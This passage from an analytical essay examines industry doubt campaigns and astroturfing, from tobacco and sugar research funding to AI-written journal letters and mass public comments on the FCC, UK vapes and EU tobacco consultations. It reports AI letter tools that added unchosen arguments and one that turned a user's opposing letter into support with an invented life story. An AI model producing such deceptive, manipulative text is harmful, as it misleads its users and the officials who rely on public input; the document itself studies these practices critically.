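Weatherall and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how well this works. Scientists compare an old treatment, known to succeed 50 per cent of the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. In every round, those who favour the new treatment test it and report the results to colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Policy makers, who run no tests, start out sceptical and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist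 sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one, though nobody in the model fakes or hides a result.

The propagandist depends on chance. If the new treatment succeeds with probability p, a study of n trials (for even n) shows fewer than half successes with probability

P = Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to n/2 − 1.

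When p is 55 per cent, about 26 per cent of 10-trial studies mislead in this way, compared with about 13 per cent of 100-trial studies. If 20 scientists each run a 10-trial study, the propagandist can expect about five misleading ones to share.

These misleading studies are also unusually persuasive. The policy makers are deciding whether the new treatment works 55 per cent or 45 per cent of the time. A study with x successes in n trials multiplies the odds in favour of 55 per cent by (0.55/0.45)²ˣ⁻ⁿ. An average 10-trial study has 5.5 successes and multiplies the odds by 1.22. The misleading studies average about 3.5 successes and multiply the odds by 0.54, so it takes about three average studies to cancel one of them.

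These figures determine how many of the scientists a policy maker must listen to directly for the two influences to balance.

| Trials per study | Studies showing under half successes | Misleading studies from 20 scientists | Share of scientists a policy maker must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.2 | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 2.7 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.01 | almost none |

The table is based on the assumption that policy makers count a study twice if they hear of it from both its author and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues kept this assumption because repetition makes evidence more influential. If policy makers noticed the duplicates, the 79 per cent figure would fall to 44 per cent.

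In the simulations, the propagandist could leave policy makers almost certain of the false view while every scientist became convinced of the true one. Adding more scientists did not generally help. If policy makers still listened to the same number of scientists, the extra studies mostly gave the propagandist more to choose from. A larger true effect did help, because fewer studies then supported the false view.

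Secondhand smoke was well suited to this tactic. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, exposed people are about 20 per cent more likely to develop lung cancer and 30 per cent more likely to develop heart disease. With increases that small, some honest studies were bound to find no effect, and the industry could quote them without paying for any research.

Sponsors can also run their own studies and publish only the convenient ones. In the model, a propagandist with the resources for 1,000 trials does best to run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures. But Weatherall and colleagues judge that sharing other people's work is the better strategy when the scientific community is large and its studies are weak. Research is expensive, may produce unwelcome results and loses credibility once readers learn who paid for it.

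A sponsor that funds research may get results it doesn't want, as the sugar industry did. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation secretly funded a review for the *New England Journal of Medicine* that discounted evidence linking sugar to heart disease. It then funded experiments on rats at the University of Birmingham, which ran until 1971. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* reports that the results suggested gut bacteria play a role in how sugar raises blood fats, and that sugar might be associated with an enzyme linked to bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project without publishing the results.

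Language models make it much cheaper to search for convenient studies. The EPA expects AI to "dramatically reduce the time required" to find relevant data for its own chemical assessments, and a sponsor can use the same tools. The EPA has to consider about 6,000 papers for glyphosate. Reading that many papers of 8,000 words each would cost roughly $500 on Astra, and reading only the abstracts would cost less than $20. A research committee in the 1950s needed staff who could follow dozens of journals. But officials can use the same search to find the studies that the sponsor left out.

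The model also makes the propagandist's job easier by assuming that messages reach every policy maker at no cost and that nobody suspects the studies were selected. A real sponsor has to pay for reach, and an official who knows that a trade association chose the studies can discount them.

A literature review can hide how its sources were selected. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) studied a research body that Philip Morris International set up in 2017 with a pledge of nearly a billion dollars. Several reviews it funded relied on studies financed by tobacco companies, without mentioning this or explaining how the reviewers chose them.

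The foundation also had ties to reviewers and journal editors. On a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, it invited one of its grantees, who gave a wholly positive review and declared no conflict of interest. Another reviewer of the same paper asked for several revisions. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers on the international tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had financial links to the foundation, and the publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. Another journal had cancelled a similar issue after its managing editor understood the foundation's tobacco connections. Cheap text generation would have made the nine papers easier to produce, but the foundation would still have needed an editor willing to publish them.

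### Letters and papers from machines

In 2025 the malaria researcher Carlos Chaccour received a critical letter about a study that he and Matthew Rudd had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter cited some of their earlier papers for claims those papers did not make. According to an article from McGill University, the letter writer, a physician, had never published a letter to an editor before 2025 and published 84 that year, on 58 topics.

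Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, then examined the records of more than 730,000 letters published from 2005 to September 2025. They found a small group of authors whose combined output rose from the bottom 5 per cent before 2023 to the top 5 per cent afterwards, largely at the expense of everyone else. *Pandora's Box* reports that the group's letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 in the *Lancet* and 122 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports that the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376 per cent. The timing strongly suggests that language models were responsible, but Chaccour and colleagues inferred this from publication patterns and did not test the text of each letter.

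In 1993 the Tobacco Institute paid Mantel $10,000 for a letter in a leading journal. Three decades later, people with no record of writing such letters placed 297 of them in two leading journals, probably at almost no cost per letter. An unknown author using a language model can evidently get letters published. But these authors seem to have wanted longer publication lists, and no account links their letters to a sponsor or to any decision by a regulator. Morley, Heidelbaugh and colleagues (2025), who edit a family medicine journal, point out that a person can now systematically search for new papers, have AI criticize them and submit the results as letters. A sponsor could do the same, though a letter from an unknown author would be much less useful to quote than one from Mantel.

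Generated text is also common in full papers. Richard She ran a detection program on biomedical articles from 13 major journals and found almost no AI-written text in those published from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, 12.4 per cent of the articles had at least one AI-written passage. The share was 32 per cent for papers from South Korean institutions and 7.4 per cent for American ones. Many of these authors may only have wanted help with their English, which most journals allow, so the figures are weak evidence of fraud.

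Invented references are a better sign of carelessness or misconduct. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found nearly 3,000 with references to publications that do not exist, according to a *Nature* newsletter reproduced in *my bot pen pal* (Jones, 2026). That is only about one paper in 800, but there were 12 times as many such papers in 2025 as in 2023.

Fake science was a big business before language models. According to *From prohibition to integration*, journals retracted a record 10,000-plus papers in 2023, and paper mills, which sell fabricated articles to researchers who need publications, contributed substantially. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so most of those papers were probably produced with older methods.

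Mass-produced papers would be most useful to a doubt campaign as material for selective sharing. In the model above, each additional misleading study halves the odds again if policy makers cannot tell it from a real one. The audits counted papers but did not trace any into a regulation or court ruling. The glyphosate review, which carried three real scientists' names, is still the better example of a compromised paper that reached official guidance.

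### A tool that criticizes studies

Tony Cox, a risk analyst with a consultancy in Colorado, has developed software that comes closer to the work of the letters programme. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, supported it through its research initiative, and Cox disclosed seed funding from the council in a published paper about the tool. Cox's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”* describes a system that uses language models to check whether papers on the health effects of exposures justify their causal claims, then suggests improvements.

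A later version reviews groups of papers at once, and Cox wanted to automate writing comments on them "as far as possible (ideally, entirely)". Cox applied this version to research on formaldehyde and leukaemia in *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles*. In April 2025 the project expanded again to check observational studies against published reporting guidelines and more recent statistical criteria.

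Better causal reasoning is a reasonable aim, and a program that applied the same checks to every study could be fairer than a hired critic. But users choose which papers to upload, and a program could find weaknesses in almost any observational study. A sponsor could therefore submit only the unwelcome studies and receive a competent critique of each. At Astra's prices, reading an 8,000-word paper and writing a 1,000-word critique costs about 14 cents, compared with an average of $12,000 per scientist in the letters programme.

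Criteria can favour one side even when a critic applies them evenly. *The Science for Profit Model* describes how the tobacco industry promoted standards for judging studies, which it had adapted from guidelines by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council. One seemingly neutral standard was to reject any finding with a relative risk below two, which would have dismissed the risks of secondhand smoke altogether. This precedent is not evidence about Cox's intentions, but it shows why the choice of criteria in such a program matters.

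The tool does not appear to have changed any decisions so far. A pilot study with authors and peer reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few people took part. Cox's May 2025 project summary mentions further tests but no use by a regulator.

### Whether counterfeits replace real names

Generated text could replace well-known scientists in doubt campaigns partly because readers have difficulty telling it from scientists' own writing. In an experiment summarized by *Large Language Models in Surgery*, experienced surgeons could not reliably distinguish ChatGPT's abstracts from their colleagues' and rated them about as highly. The *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* have also printed letters from unknown authors. If a campaign needs only something that looks like a scientific objection, it may no longer need a well-known scientist. The surgical experiment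 was an easy test for the model, however, because ChatGPT only had to write up a study that someone else had done, using real data that a statistician had already processed.

The opposite view is that a known name becomes more valuable when anyone can produce the prose. A long, polished critique used to be a sign of weeks of competent work. *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing undermine* (Bietti and Bangerter, 2026) argues that cheaper production changes what a scientific text signals. Readers who can no longer judge effort from the page may rely more on who signed it. Sponsors would then compete for the same few people, and the higher fees could soon use up the small saving from free text. If the analysis in the Mantel example became free too, the price of the name could rise by 82 per cent before the sponsor was worse off.

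The clearest record of a text changing a decision supports the second view. In 1969 the sugar industry's research foundation sent a report to the US National Institute of Dental Research, which was planning a national programme against tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compared the report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals and found that the call copied or paraphrased 78 per cent of it. The programme's priorities omitted research that might have harmed the industry.

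The foundation had carefully built contacts in government. Its president had worked for the National Institutes of Health, and it had moved its offices close to theirs. Eight of the nine members of the government's steering committee had also attended the industry's expert panel that October. The foundation did not deny that sugar damages teeth, but it steered attention towards remedies other than eating less of it. The report might have influenced the institute without these contacts, since the two sides' priorities already overlapped, but an anonymous document of the same quality would probably have had less effect.

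Whether a doubt campaign needs a real scientist can depend on the audience. A busy editor filling a letters page, or someone scrolling past a headline, rarely checks an author's record, so a fake expert may be good enough. A court makes witnesses answer questions in person, and a government panel usually knows its experts, so a sponsor still needs a real scientist there.

Models also let a willing scientist publish more under their own name. Mantel wrote for the industry only occasionally, and each analysis took time. With a model to draft and calculate, the same person could answer every unwelcome study in the field. One of the letter writers in the McGill University article published 234 letters in 2024, more than four a week, after none the year before. But a sudden burst of letters from one author made Chaccour suspicious, so a sponsor that used a respected name this often would risk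 discrediting it.

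## Front groups and mass public comments

Officials pay attention to how many people support a position as well as to their credentials, so sponsors also spend money to look popular. They may fund a front group that hides their involvement, or a mass comment campaign, in which one organizer arranges many submissions to a public consultation. Either becomes astroturfing when it makes an organized effort look like spontaneous public opinion. The biggest comment campaigns of the past fifteen years needed hardly any writing. Language models can write as many letters from apparent citizens as a sponsor wants, but their main contribution so far has been to make arranged letters look different from one another.

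### How a front group is set up

The British fight over plain cigarette packs is an unusually well-documented case of companies working through other organizations. In *Standardised tobacco packaging*, Hatchard, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) used 422 documents, most of them public, to identify 121 organizations that opposed the policy from 2011 to 2013. Twelve made tobacco products or packaging, and 82 of the other 109 had a financial relationship with at least one of the four big tobacco companies.

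That does not make all 82 front groups. Only ten received core funding or money for the campaign. Thirty had tobacco companies as members or donors. The remaining 42 were law firms, public relations firms, research consultancies and universities that had tobacco companies as clients.

Forest, a smokers' rights group, is the clearest case of a company-funded group. British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International paid its core costs. In February 2012, shortly before the government's consultation opened, Forest launched a campaign called Hands Off Our Packs. The campaign's head, Angela Harbutt, asked people at the launch to sign up and spread the word. The director of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, appeared in the campaign's film, and the chief executive of a packaging company gave it an interview. The campaign also hired street marketers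 in 30 cities to help find supporters.

Tobacco companies needed such allies partly because officials had become wary of the industry and were less suspicious of a think tank or a newsagents' association. A World Health Organization treaty obliges governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, and the British government had promised to publish details of its meetings with tobacco companies.

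Anyone who searched for the financial ties could have found most of them, but people who came across the arguments in the press rarely learned of the ties. Hatchard and colleagues studied the 43 organizations that had such ties and campaigned in their own name. These organizations declared the ties in 27 of 150 public communications and 15 of 31 letters to politicians and officials.

Organizations with financial ties to tobacco companies also wrote 50 of the 57 research reports that opponents used. Of 42 reports by the companies and their contractors, 41 named the funder. But campaigners who cited industry-funded research mentioned the funding in only 6 of 20 press releases and 4 of 35 lobbying letters. A sponsor can therefore disclose its funding in a report and still benefit when people reading the press releases and letters don't know who paid. Philip Morris International also commissioned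 a legal opinion from Lord Hoffmann, a retired senior judge, who argued that banning the use of a trademark deprives its owner of property. The company's public relations adviser sent the opinion to the minister for intellectual property and called it "telling".

Hatchard and colleagues counted activities, not money, so the best available price for a front group is still the $510,000 that electric utilities budgeted for ICE's three test cities. The mission statement, website and first press releases needed to set up such a group might come to 5,000 words. A professional charging a dollar a word would write them for $5,000, about 1 per cent of ICE's budget, and GPT-6.2 Astra would write them for 27 cents. Most of the remaining money goes on making the group known and finding people to speak for it.

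Companies also pay allies between campaigns. Hatchard and colleagues describe membership fees and long-term subsidies as "latent political capital" that companies can draw on in a dispute. A company that has paid a retailers' association for ten years can ask for its help without adding to the campaign budget. The ICE and oil industry budgets therefore probably understate the cost of apparent public support, so text probably makes up a smaller share of the full cost than of those budgets.

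### Postcards and petitions on plain packs

The consultation on plain packs ran from April to August 2012 and drew 668,433 responses, more than any earlier British consultation. All but 2,444 were campaign responses, according to *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), an article on the AI news site Bot Mutiny that cites the figures as a precedent for later cases. Organizers gathered the campaign responses as postcards, standard letters and petition signatures, so a quarter of a million people could respond with the same few hundred words.

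Hatchard and colleagues counted 427,812 campaign submissions against plain tobacco packaging. Five campaigns that tobacco companies paid for directly produced 98 per cent of them. Hands Off Our Packs collected 269,854, Imperial Tobacco's own campaign collected 120,247, and the Tobacco Retailers' Alliance, which received money from three of the companies, collected 26,530. The campaign submissions outside this count, about 238,000, must have come mostly from groups that supported plain packaging.

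Opponents sent about 64 per cent of the campaign responses, although polls found that only 11 per cent of the public opposed the measure. Even if every signature was genuine, the total was a poor guide to public opinion because it mainly reflected which side had paid for more recruiting. Some opponents nonetheless presented the consultation as a referendum. Because so many submissions shared their wording, officials could at least tell which ones belonged to a campaign.

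### Paying for comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General found that an industry coalition, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). That works out to 49 cents a comment, or about 66 cents in 2026 prices.

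Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to Fortune (2021). The coalition hired six lead generators, companies that collect potential customers' details, to find real supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the comments instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that the campaign's organizers ignored "red flags", and that one vendor, an advertising company, had faked almost all its evidence of consent in at least three other campaigns. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Some vendors later settled with the state.

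The coalition was paying for the appearance that millions of people agreed with it. A vendor that promised real supporters could increase its profit by inventing them, because it would not have to buy them gift cards. This risk exists in any market for apparent public support, where the client wants a large number of supporters and has little reason to check that they are real.

Writing the comments was a trivial part of the campaign's cost. At current prices, generating 8.5 million different 100-word comments would cost about $45,000 on Astra and under $600 on GPT-6 Luna. Even the higher figure is about 1 per cent of what the coalition paid. Free text would not have made the campaign noticeably cheaper, but varied wording would have made it harder to detect.

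### Automated comments on flavored vapes

The following year someone flooded a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consultation on flavors in tobacco products, including e-cigarette liquids, with fake comments. Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* puts their number at more than 255,000. The comments came from four IP addresses, carried no signatures and each followed one of four templates. The sender had copied three templates from a letter that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had sent to the head of the FDA, and the fourth from a form letter by California's health department.

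The comments supported stricter rules, arguing that manufacturers used flavors and packaging to make their products more appealing and addictive. Nobody has publicly identified the sender, who might have been an over-eager supporter of the rules or an opponent trying to discredit the consultation. Vaping organizations feared the confusion would discourage their own supporters from commenting.

The text cost the sender nothing, but FDA staff must read and approve each comment before publication. At one minute per comment, 255,000 comments would take 4,250 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. By 9 July 2018, more than 517,000 submissions were waiting. Mass comments can therefore delay a regulator even if they persuade nobody and are copied from a template.

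These details need some caution. Tobacco Reporter, a trade magazine, took them from RegWatch and Vaping 360, two outlets that favor vaping and had an interest in discrediting comments against flavors. RegWatch relied on unnamed sources at the FDA.

### The UK vapes consultation

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about its plans for a "smokefree generation" and for reducing vaping by young people, including a proposal to restrict the sale of disposable vapes. Of the 118,756 responses, the Department of Health and Social Care flagged 90,835, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath obtained details through a freedom of information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.

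Bot Mutiny, the fullest account of what the bots did, reports that none of the flagged responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9 per cent of those disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. The sender did not need to write any text, so producing it cannot have been the bottleneck.

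If the department had counted every response, 81.3 per cent would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the 27,921 responses it accepted, 79.6 per cent supported them. That is roughly 22,200 genuine respondents in favor and 5,700 against, assuming that all of them answered the question. About 16,500 fake responses would have produced a tie. The sender submitted more than five times that many, which probably made the attempt easier to notice.

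The department did not fully disclose its detection methods. It said that the flagged data did not fit the path a person would take through the online form, and that the responses were often duplicated and arrived rapidly from a few IP addresses. The sender apparently submitted answers directly, without imitating someone filling in the form.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department refused their request for all the responses on cost grounds and withheld the technical and demographic data under exemptions in the freedom of information law. It eventually released a summary table and a file of the answers. The answers were so similar that many of the flagged responses were unlikely to be genuine. Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not attribute the source, intent or commercial sponsorship, but they thought the scale and consistency suggested a coordinated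 campaign, and pointed to the tobacco industry's earlier campaigns. The *Guardian* described the episode as an attempt to use AI, but the paper refers only to bots and automated responses, and a simple program could have produced the answers.

The campaign failed. The department excluded the flagged responses, and Parliament later passed the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026 and bans businesses from selling disposable vapes.

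In *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the University of Bath describes the study as providing both the "first peer-reviewed evidence" and the "first documented evidence" of such interference. The FDA case weakens the second, broader claim, because that consultation was also a formal one about public health, took place five years earlier, and received nearly three times as many fake comments. The evidence for the FDA case comes from trade reporting and unnamed officials, so the British study can reasonably be called the first peer-reviewed account, though the attack it describes was probably not the first of its kind.

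### Personalized emails in Southern California

A campaign against clean-air rules in California had real organizers and a real mailing list. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models and charged a fee to makers, distributors and installers of gas models, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

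A California air agency that usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item received more than 20,000 emails opposing a proposal. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it or what it cost.

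CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, which he called "grueling work at times". If all 20,000 messages came from that outreach, about one contact in 25 produced a message. Generating 20,000 emails of 150 words each would cost $160 on Astra at current prices, but few organizations have contact details for half a million people who might agree to send one.

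It is not clear whether the campaign's emails were written by AI, lightly varied from templates, or a mixture. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing customized letters instead of form letters, but the company did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

Some of the 20,000 messages may also have been sent without the apparent sender's consent. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the apparent senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were false, and the district concluded that it could not make a definitive finding from them. People who had not written might also have been more likely to reply.

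The board rejected the rules seven to five. One changed vote would have made a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly played a part. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. The federal prosecutor for the area had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about the cost of changing their appliances. The headline's word "swayed" is stronger than this evidence supports.

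Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, described such campaigns as an "emerging fossil fuel industry playbook". Plummer mentioned a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina and a San Francisco Bay Area campaign on a rival platform, Speak4. Ohio officials have received "seemingly fake" comments against renewable energy, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Campaigners there worry about comments attributed to people who never authorized them or do not exist. The digest does not link the Ohio comments to AI or to a sponsor, so they are better evidence that false comments remain a problem than that language models have made the problem worse.

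### Philip Morris's response tool

In 2026 Philip Morris International gave smokers a tool that wrote their comments for them. The European Commission was preparing to revise the EU's laws on tobacco products and advertising, and had invited the public to comment in their own words. More than 80,000 comments arrived in a month, whereas 97 per cent of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer ran over 65,000 of them, from 15 countries, through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. According to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions* (2026), 35 per cent were very likely written entirely by AI. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) puts the figure at about 30 per cent.

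The company advertised the tool, "Your Voice Your Choice", on yellow posters in tobacco shops and on the website of IQOS, its heated tobacco brand. A code on the posters led people to questions about whether they smoked, what they used and what mattered to them. The tool then wrote a first-person comment for them to submit. Posters and emails to customers mentioned Philip Morris only in small print, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), an article by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group.

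Eleven of the twelve "important aspects" that users could select led to arguments against stricter rules, as did every optional "further concern". NL Times reports that the investigators linked 370 Dutch comments to the tool with high confidence, and only six of these supported tighter regulation. That ratio alone is weak evidence of steering, because people who scan a code in a tobacco shop are likely to oppose tobacco rules anyway. The automated tests are stronger evidence, because in them the tool often added arguments that the user had not selected, such as that stricter rules could backfire or that alternative nicotine products were less harmful.

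Philip Morris denied steering anyone. In *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026), the company said that users kept full control and could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. Users probably did have that control, but people who wanted help with writing would be less likely to rewrite the result. Rik Joosen, who studies EU lobbying at Leiden University, thought the tool had brought citizens into the process, but not with their "own, genuine, and unsteered voice".

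The 35 per cent figure does not measure the company's campaign. The National Committee Against Smoking reports that about 22,500 comments were AI-written, but some of their senders will have used a chatbot on their own initiative to express their own views. Other companies were active too. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, stated that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. In the Netherlands, investigators judged 71 per cent of 786 comments to be AI-written, but firmly linked only 370, or 47 per cent of the total, to Philip Morris's tool.

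Unlike the British vapes form, this consultation depended on written answers, so generated text helped the company by saving its supporters time. If each comment takes fifteen minutes to write, 22,500 of them would take more than 5,600 hours, and many people would not bother. A standard letter would have saved the same time, as the postcards did in 2012, but generated comments don't share their wording, so each looks like the work of a different person.

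The tool did not attract more people than earlier campaigns had. In 2012 tobacco companies paid for campaigns that gathered 420,394 submissions in Britain alone, five times as many as the whole EU consultation received from all sides. The difference is probably due to effort. The company had the tool, the shops and a list of customers, but each person still had to log in to an account before the Commission would accept a comment, whereas someone in the street can sign a petition in seconds.

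In August 2026 the Dutch Advertising Code Committee ruled that Philip Morris's campaign was tobacco advertising and broke Dutch law, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026), published by a Dutch anti-smoking foundation. The committee objected to the slogan "Your freedom of choice is at risk" and to the way the campaign repeatedly promoted alternatives to cigarettes as better and less harmful. It recommended that the company stop advertising in this way.

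### A letter tool that changed the writer's mind

In 2026, twelve states filed an antitrust lawsuit over Paramount's proposed $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., and a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities invited people to write to California's attorney general in support of the deal. Rachel Antell, who works with film archives, used the group's website to write a letter opposing it. The site's tool turned her letter into one supporting the merger and invented a life story for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

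Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly opposes the merger, calls the organization a fake consumer group. The group does not disclose its donors and denies that Paramount funds it directly, so indirect funding remains possible. Antell's experience is a single test, and nobody has reported how many letters the tool produced or whether they had any effect. But the test does show that a letter can carry a real name and a personal story even though neither the story nor the opinion is the sender's. Antell noticed this when reading the letter, but someone who clicked through quickly might have sent it.

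### When a standard letter is a real opinion

Defenders of mass comments reply that people often sign things they did not write. People don't usually consider a petition fraudulent just because its signatories all endorse the same sentence, and many people with strong views write badly or have no time. Campaigners for public causes use the same methods. The Critic's opinion article *Disengaging from the stakeholders* cites a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance that received 473,461 responses, 99.9 per cent of them through copy-and-paste forms from large non-governmental organizations such as Friends of the Earth. Supporters of plain tobacco packaging also ran campaigns in 2012.

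An EU consultation on nicotine taxes in late 2025 drew 18,480 responses, mostly from people who opposed the taxes. Anti-nicotine campaigners claimed that the industry had swamped it, and a Commission official thought that some responses were probably coordinated. The Critic disagreed, citing an analysis by the pro-vaping website Clearing the Air that found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. Phrases said to suggest industry involvement, such as "harm reduction", each appeared in fewer than 1,500 responses, although the campaigners had claimed more than 6,000. Respondents also had to create an account and verify it in two steps, which makes bulk submission by bots much harder. Organizers suggested arguments in a few cases, but only 133 responses came through copy-and-paste forms.

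The account requirement is good evidence that most of those respondents were real people. The lack of repeated text is weaker evidence that they wrote independently, because a tool like Philip Morris's can give every user a different comment. Analysts used to find coordinated comments by looking for repeated text, but that test now misses the more sophisticated campaigns. Neither fact shows that the respondents were representative, since vapers facing a tax have more reason to comment than everyone else, as smokers did in 2012.

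A reasonable test is whether a real person agreed to send the comment and understood it. Copy-and-paste forms usually pass because the sender sees the text and the organizer's name. The FCC comments fail both parts. Philip Morris's tool falls in between because real people used it and could read the comment, but the company's name was in small print and the tool added arguments they had not chosen. Official consultations would treat both sides fairly if they applied the same test to health charities as to tobacco companies.

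Genuine respondents can be ignored when officials cannot apply such a test. In October 2026 the Commission summarized the questionnaire it had run alongside its call for comments on tobacco rules. In *A story of two consultations*, published by Clearing the Air, Beckett complains that the summary ignored all 82,087 free-text comments from the earlier exercise, and thinks the Commission found them inconvenient. The Commission might have had other reasons, but the omission excluded people who wrote their own comments as well as those who used Philip Morris's tool.

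Beckett also cites an analysis in which 88 per cent of the free-text comments opposed restrictions on nicotine pouches and similar products, and only 20 per cent opposed restrictions on cigarettes. Many vapers and former smokers may really make this distinction, but some of the pattern could come from Philip Morris's tool, since the Dutch advertising committee found that its options always referred to "less harmful alternatives".

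### Disputing evidence or opposing a rule

Most of these comment campaigns asked officials to drop, adopt or approve something. They did not dispute an established finding, so they were not doubt campaigns.

| Case | Submissions in question | Where the words came from | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK plain packs, 2012 | 427,812 opposing | Postcards, standard letters, petitions | The rule; accompanying research reports also disputed the evidence |
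| US net neutrality, 2017 | 8.5 million | Paid vendors | The rules due for repeal |
| US vape flavors, 2018 | More than 255,000 | Four copied templates | Nothing; they supported restrictions |
| UK disposable vapes, 2023 | 90,835 | No text | The rule |
| Southern California gas appliances, 2025 | More than 20,000 | CiviClick; the role of AI is unclear | The rule, mainly its cost |
| EU tobacco laws, 2026 | About 22,500 AI-written | Philip Morris's tool and others | The rules, with some claims about harm and likely effects |
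| Paramount merger, 2026 | Unknown | AI letter tool | The states' lawsuit |

The campaign against plain packs comes closest to being a doubt campaign. Academic and government reviews concluded that the policy would probably reduce how many young people took up smoking, while reports with industry ties stressed a lack of evidence that it would work. Some uncertainty was reasonable in 2012, before any country had tried the policy for long. But the organizers of Hands Off Our Packs mostly talked about the "nanny state", an objection that doesn't depend on doubting the evidence.

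The EU campaign mixed the two. The claim that alternative products are less harmful than cigarettes does not contradict the evidence that smoking kills. But the prediction that tighter rules would backfire is a claim about evidence, and the tool sometimes added it to the comments of people who had not selected it. A campaign can use generated text this way to spread a sponsor's factual claims through thousands of apparently personal letters, whereas in 2012 it could put one slogan on a postcard.

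Comments can help a doubt campaign without disputing any finding, because they can give officials a political reason to wait. In July 2013, after a record number of responses, the British government announced that it would delay a decision on plain cigarette packs until it saw evidence from Australia. Parliament approved them in March 2015. Hatchard and colleagues measured the campaigners' activities but not their influence, so it remains unknown whether the signatures, the research reports or the lobbying contributed most to the delay.

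## Advertising, media access and answers from AI assistants

Officials who run a consultation have to deal with the comments they receive, but nobody else has to read what a campaign writes, so sponsors have usually paid to put it in front of people. Language models do not lower the price of a newspaper advertisement, but they could change the cost of reaching people if automated accounts can attract an audience or if AI assistants repeat a campaign's text when answering questions.

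### Paying for space

The cigarette companies' Frank Statement of January 1954 reached an estimated 43,245,000 Americans in 258 cities, according to *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* (2002). That was about a quarter of the population, though the estimate probably counts everyone who saw the newspapers, including people who didn't read the statement. The sponsors wrote the text once and paid to print it in 448 newspapers.

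The industry also paid to circulate journalism that suited it. In January 1968 *True*, a men's magazine, printed an article by Stanley Frank that disputed the dangers of smoking. Consumers Union's *The truth about ... True's Article on Smoking* (1968) reported that Tiderock, a public relations firm working for the Tobacco Institute, ordered about 600,000 reprints and mailed them first class to doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals. Each came with a note signed "THE EDITORS". Five cigarette manufacturers bought and mailed some 450,000 more, and individual companies paid for most of a $60,000 series of newspaper advertisements for the article.

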